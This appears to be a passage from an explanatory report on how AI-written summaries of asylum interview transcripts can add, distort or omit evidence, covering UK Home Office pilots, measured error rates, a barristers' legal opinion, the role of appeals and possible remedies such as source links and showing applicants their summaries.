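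If scores cannot separate people near the cut-off, an office could choose among them by lottery. Some of the "la Caixa" readers suggested a lottery for all proposals that passed the initial screening. The foundation refused because it considered about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review immature and thought the interviews essential. A lottery limited to the last few places would avoid most of the risk of funding immature proposals. The office could also truthfully tell those who lost the draw that nobody had found their proposals worse than the winners'.

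Of these remedies, random checks probably do the most good for the effort. Each month, an official could reread eight of the 80 low-ranked disability files from the original documents, without seeing their scores. At a minute a page, that would take about eight hours. If one in ten of the 80 were seriously misplaced, the official would have a 57% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 92% chance within three months. The office could then look for the cause, such as a scanner that made some letters unreadable, and correct every file it affected, including that of the man who was 20th.

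## Appeals against AI-written summaries

An AI summary can affect a decision without proposing an outcome, because it can change what the official reads. By contrast, when a model places a file low in a queue, the official may still eventually read all of it.

### How a summary can change a decision

Suppose a man claims asylum because he printed leaflets for an opposition party. The transcript of his interview has fifty pages and 180 answers. In answer 112, he says that two months after he fled, police came to his mother's flat with his photograph and asked where he was. An AI system condenses the transcript to one page for the caseworker who will decide his claim. The summary could go wrong in four ways.

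| Fault | What the caseworker reads | What he might find in the refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Police arrested him in 2021, which he never said | The arrest, which he can deny |
| Distortion | Police telephoned his mother | The telephone call, which he can correct |
| Emphasis | Half a line on the visit, after a long passage on his hopes of finding work | Much more about work than about the police |
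| Omission | Nothing about the visit | Nothing about the visit |

If the summary omits answer 112, the caseworker might write that the applicant has not shown that the police are still looking for him. She might write the same if she had read the answer and disbelieved it, although a careful caseworker would explain why she disbelieved it. The applicant will probably assume that she disbelieved him, and may then spend his appeal defending his honesty when he only needed to point to answer 112.

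An addition is easier to discover. РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of a *Guardian* report, describes a Moroccan woman whose asylum refusal cited a British government note on conditions in Morocco. The note had a title, so people could look for it, but on appeal a judge could not find it, and the Home Office team responsible for such notes could not confirm that it existed. The judge thought the earlier decision showed signs of AI use. It is unclear whether the Home Office or the tribunal that first heard her case introduced the note, or with what tool.

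The man in the example has few chances to discover the omission.

1. After the interview, he can check the transcript and ask for corrections. It contains answer 112, so he finds nothing wrong.
2. While his claim is pending, the AI system produces the summary. Unless somebody tells him, he does not know that it exists.
3. When he gets the refusal letter, he can notice that the caseworker did not mention the visit, but he cannot tell why.
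4. He can request a copy of his personal data, which should include the summary if the office kept it. The office normally has a month to reply, and he normally has fourteen days to appeal.
5. At the appeal, his lawyer can compare the letter with the transcript and point to answer 112. He could win this way without ever learning about the summary.

Studies of other kinds of text suggest such faults are not rare. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check AI-written notes of medical consultations and reported rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that AI summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations, which can distort a finding. Neither study involved asylum interviews, which often take place through an interpreter.

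### The Home Office's pilots

The UK Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on applicants' home countries. Both use GPT-4o, a 2024 model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which summarises a six-month investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

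The Home Office piloted the tools between May and December 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy search tool saved 37 minutes per case, mostly while caseworkers were writing decisions. Caseworkers reported these times themselves, and the department chose their units based on availability, so the savings might differ elsewhere.

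Illingworth's blog post *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) argues that the 23 minutes are time spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is plausible but does not prove that caseworkers skipped pages. A person can read fifty pages in about 49 minutes, or roughly a minute a page. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so they may have saved time on rereading.

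In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The department therefore measured time savings and confidence using summaries that had already passed a check. Even so, six of the 26 survey respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only eleven (42%) thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

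The reported saving appears to leave out the specialists' time. A specialist has to read the transcript to find omissions reliably, and reading the transcript for the man in the example would take about fifty minutes. That is more than twice the time a caseworker saves, so the department would lose time overall if it checked every summary this carefully.

The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. Assessors found that similar proportions of sampled decisions met the standard with and without the tool, but the evaluation does not give the sample size. Quality was also poor to begin with. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems, cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". With that many existing errors, a small sample could easily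 miss a few more. Eleven caseworkers told researchers that they did not think the summary tool had influenced their decisions, but people cannot easily notice the effect of information that a summary leaves out.

### What replaced the full check

All asylum caseworkers had access to the policy search tool from July 2025, and the summary tool followed on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, repeated the 9% and 23% figures in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament. When an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. He added that evaluation and feedback arrangements for the new tool were still "being set out". He did not mention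 anyone checking summaries before use.

EIN, an immigration law news service, reports in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* that the department had specialists review a sample of 203 summaries between April and July. They failed 22% at the first review, then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original sample.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April–July 2026 |
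|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Reasons to fail a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for consistency |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |
| What caseworkers received | Only summaries that had passed | Almost entirely unchecked summaries |

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of summaries, assuming about 70,000 cases over four months with one summary each. The true share may be a little higher because the tool went live only at the end of April. The department has not published the number of summaries. A sample this small can still measure the error rate if the department chose it fairly, but checking so few summaries cannot keep faulty ones from caseworkers. If the sample was typical, about 150 of every 1,000 summaries would fail both reviews,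 and caseworkers would receive nearly all of those 150.

The two checks used different standards, so their results don't show that the tool got worse after the pilot. Illingworth cites a freedom of information reply that describes the marking form for live use. The form has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on a low relevance score alone. The specialists could therefore have passed the summary that left out answer 112 if they found it consistent and useful. The 15% figure may leave out many of the errors that are hardest for applicants to discover.

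Caseworkers can also report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. This count is a poor measure of how common errors are, because a caseworker who relies on the summary will not notice an omission, and one who spots the omission by reading the transcript can carry on without reporting it.

There is less of a check on the policy search tool. In April, Norris told Parliament that testing of the tool was continuing, but according to EIN, the minister Anna Turley confirmed in August that it had stopped. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the tool summarises country notes that are themselves summaries. If it repeatedly left out the same fact about a country, it could harm many applicants from there. But the department publishes its country notes, so a lawyer can compare a refusal with the full note without seeing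 the tool's output.

The tools' effect on the department's overall speed is unclear too. Open Rights Group found that monthly initial decisions from April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. The 23 minutes saved in a pilot therefore did not guarantee faster decisions, but these figures do not show that the summary tool slowed anyone down, since staffing, policy changes and the mix of cases could all have contributed.

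### The legal opinion and the department's case

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion that it had commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) sets out several grounds on which the use of the tools may be unlawful:

- **Procedural fairness:** applicants have a right to know that the department is using AI on their claims and how, and to receive the summaries.
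- **Relevant evidence:** a caseworker who relies on a summary may fail to consider something important in the transcript.
- **Errors of fact:** an inaccurate summary may lead to a decision that rests on a serious factual mistake.
- **Duty of inquiry:** the department must investigate how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions.
- **Data protection:** the department may breach its duties if summaries of personal data are inaccurate and applicants cannot see and correct them.

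The man in the example would have trouble using the second and third grounds, because he would need evidence that the caseworker relied on the summary. The fairness argument is more practical, since he would only have to show that the department did not tell him about the summary or give it to him. The department does not dispute that this is its general practice. In an undated answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister confirmed that it gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

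The barristers concluded that this secrecy is "likely to be unlawful". They wrote their opinion for a campaign group that wants the tools suspended, and a court might disagree. In the Chinook case, a Canadian judge considered the use of AI irrelevant once he had found that an officer made the decision. But a British court could distinguish Chinook, a spreadsheet that displays information, from a tool that writes new text about an applicant's evidence.

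The opinion also criticised the apparent lack of clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. Norris's April answer partly addresses this, because he told Parliament that they must read all the evidence. However, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June briefing from Open Rights Group, states that the department does not require caseworkers to check the summary against that evidence.

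The department argues that trained caseworkers decide claims and the tools only help them navigate the material. A spokesperson repeated this to WIRED in October and promised updated evaluations of the rollout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A better argument for the tool is that people also overlook things. A tired caseworker might forget answer 112 after reading fifty pages, and a good summary would remind her of it. The pilots did not measure how often caseworkers without a summary overlook important statements, so nobody knows whether the tool increases or reduces omissions.

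This argument works best if the caseworker reads the transcript too. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* quotes Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP and barrister, who said that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents". The department officially agrees with him, but caseworkers may be too busy to read them all. According to EIN, an inspection report recommended making quality a core objective again alongside productivity, which the department accepted. WIRED reported that the borders inspector was considering whether to inspect the AI tools. He had already found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of them "were varied".

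### When a fresh hearing cures the fault

A refused asylum seeker in Britain can usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge considers the evidence anew and can hear from the appellant. This new hearing is the best reply to worries about AI-written summaries, and supporters of a single appeal rely on it.

A fresh hearing does not help someone who misses the deadline to appeal. Those who do appeal face a long wait, which averaged nearly fifty weeks in April 2025, according to EIN. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that the backlog had reached 104,400 asylum appeals by spring 2026, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Someone who wins after a year has still spent that year without refugee status. If the summary leaves out a contradiction that would have counted against an applicant, the caseworker may wrongly grant the claim,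 and the applicant will not appeal.

A fresh hearing also depends on the judge working from the original evidence. A person's credibility can depend on when they first mentioned something. In September 2026, in a case that did not involve AI, the First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeals of two Turkish Kurdish brothers, partly because neither had mentioned his alleged detentions at an early screening interview. Solicitors Journal's *MU & Anor v Secretary of State for the Home Department* reports that both had answered "no" when officials asked whether they had been detained. If an AI summary left out something an applicant had said at his interview, and a judge mistook the summary for his full account, he could appear to have invented it later. Somebody would have to check the transcript to discover the error.

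Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot and may use it to prepare hearings and write decisions. The training materials encourage them to use it for case outlines, summaries of the parties' evidence, timelines and lists of disputed issues, which can go into a decision template. Judges must not use it for analysis and remain responsible for their decisions. The courts service replied that the tool is mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and does not help to weigh evidence or arguments. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* also reports a trial of AI transcription in the immigration tribunals.

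These reports establish that judges may use AI summaries but not how often they do, or whether they also read the originals. A list of issues probably poses more risk than a timeline, because if the list omits the question of whether police are still looking for the appellant, the judge may write a thorough decision that never answers it. Judges can also ask the tool to compare a draft decision with summaries of the evidence and submissions and identify anything they have missed, but if a summary left out answer 112, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

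A second summary may add little protection if both models tend to make the same errors. Suppose the department's summary and the tribunal's each have a 10% chance of leaving out answer 112. If the errors are independent, both will omit it in 1% of cases. But if both models tend to overlook short remarks late in a long interview, the figure could be close to 10%. The hearing should reduce this risk, because the appellant or his lawyer can tell the judge about the visit in person, though an appellant without a lawyer might not realise that he needs to.

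Parliament may also replace the tribunal. *The Court That Marked Its Own Homework*, an opinion piece from August 2026, explains that the Immigration and Asylum Bill would set up a new appeals body. The Home Office would initially recruit its members, who would not need to be lawyers. If Parliament passes the bill as it stands, the case for relying on a fresh hearing will depend on whether the new reviewers are independent enough and have enough time to read the transcripts.

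### Remedies for a faulty summary

The obvious technical remedy is to link every sentence of a summary to its source. The tool's designers left out source references in the pilot to keep it simple, and some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved. With links, a caseworker could quickly discover that the applicant never mentioned an arrest in 2021, or that police visited his mother rather than telephoning her. But links would not help the caseworker find facts that the summary omits.

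To reveal omissions, the software would have to mark the parts of the transcript that the summary did not use. If the summary drew on 60 of the 180 answers, the caseworker would have to check the other 120, many of them about dates and spellings. At ten seconds each, this would take twenty minutes, almost all of the 23 minutes saved. She could limit the check to proposed refusals, where an overlooked answer is most likely to harm the applicant.

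Showing applicants the summary before the decision would probably catch more omissions and take less official time. Applicants know what they said and which parts matter most to them. The department already lets them correct the interview record, so it could send the summary with the transcript. They could check both while they wait for a decision, so this need not cause much delay. To prevent applicants from adding new claims, the department could ask for the number of each answer that the summary left out or got wrong. Applicants who cannot read English would need a translation, and some would need a lawyer to recognise which omissions mattered.

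This remedy is less suitable for summaries of country policy, because an applicant may not know what the government's notes contain. Naming the note and the passages the caseworker used would be more useful there, so that a lawyer or refugee organisation could check them.

The department should keep the summary on file with the model version, as it should with other AI outputs. It should also keep the instructions given to the model and a record of whether the caseworker opened the transcript. The department has refused to publish these instructions, but it could disclose them to an appeal reviewer in confidence. If it also sent the summary with the refusal letter, the man in the example could spot the omission in time to appeal.

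The department could also change its marking form so that a summary fails if it leaves out an important fact. This would cost almost nothing and make the published error rate more informative. It would not help an applicant whose summary nobody sampled, unless specialists found a pattern and reopened similar cases.

Finally, the rules could require appeal reviewers to read the original transcript before relying on any AI summary of it. At fifty minutes each, reading the transcripts for 104,400 appeals would take 87,000 hours, or a year's work for 58 people with 1,500 hours each for casework. That is a lot of work, but judges who consider the evidence afresh should already be doing much of it. If the tribunal reads summaries instead of transcripts, the department can no longer rely on the appeal to correct a caseworker who did the same.
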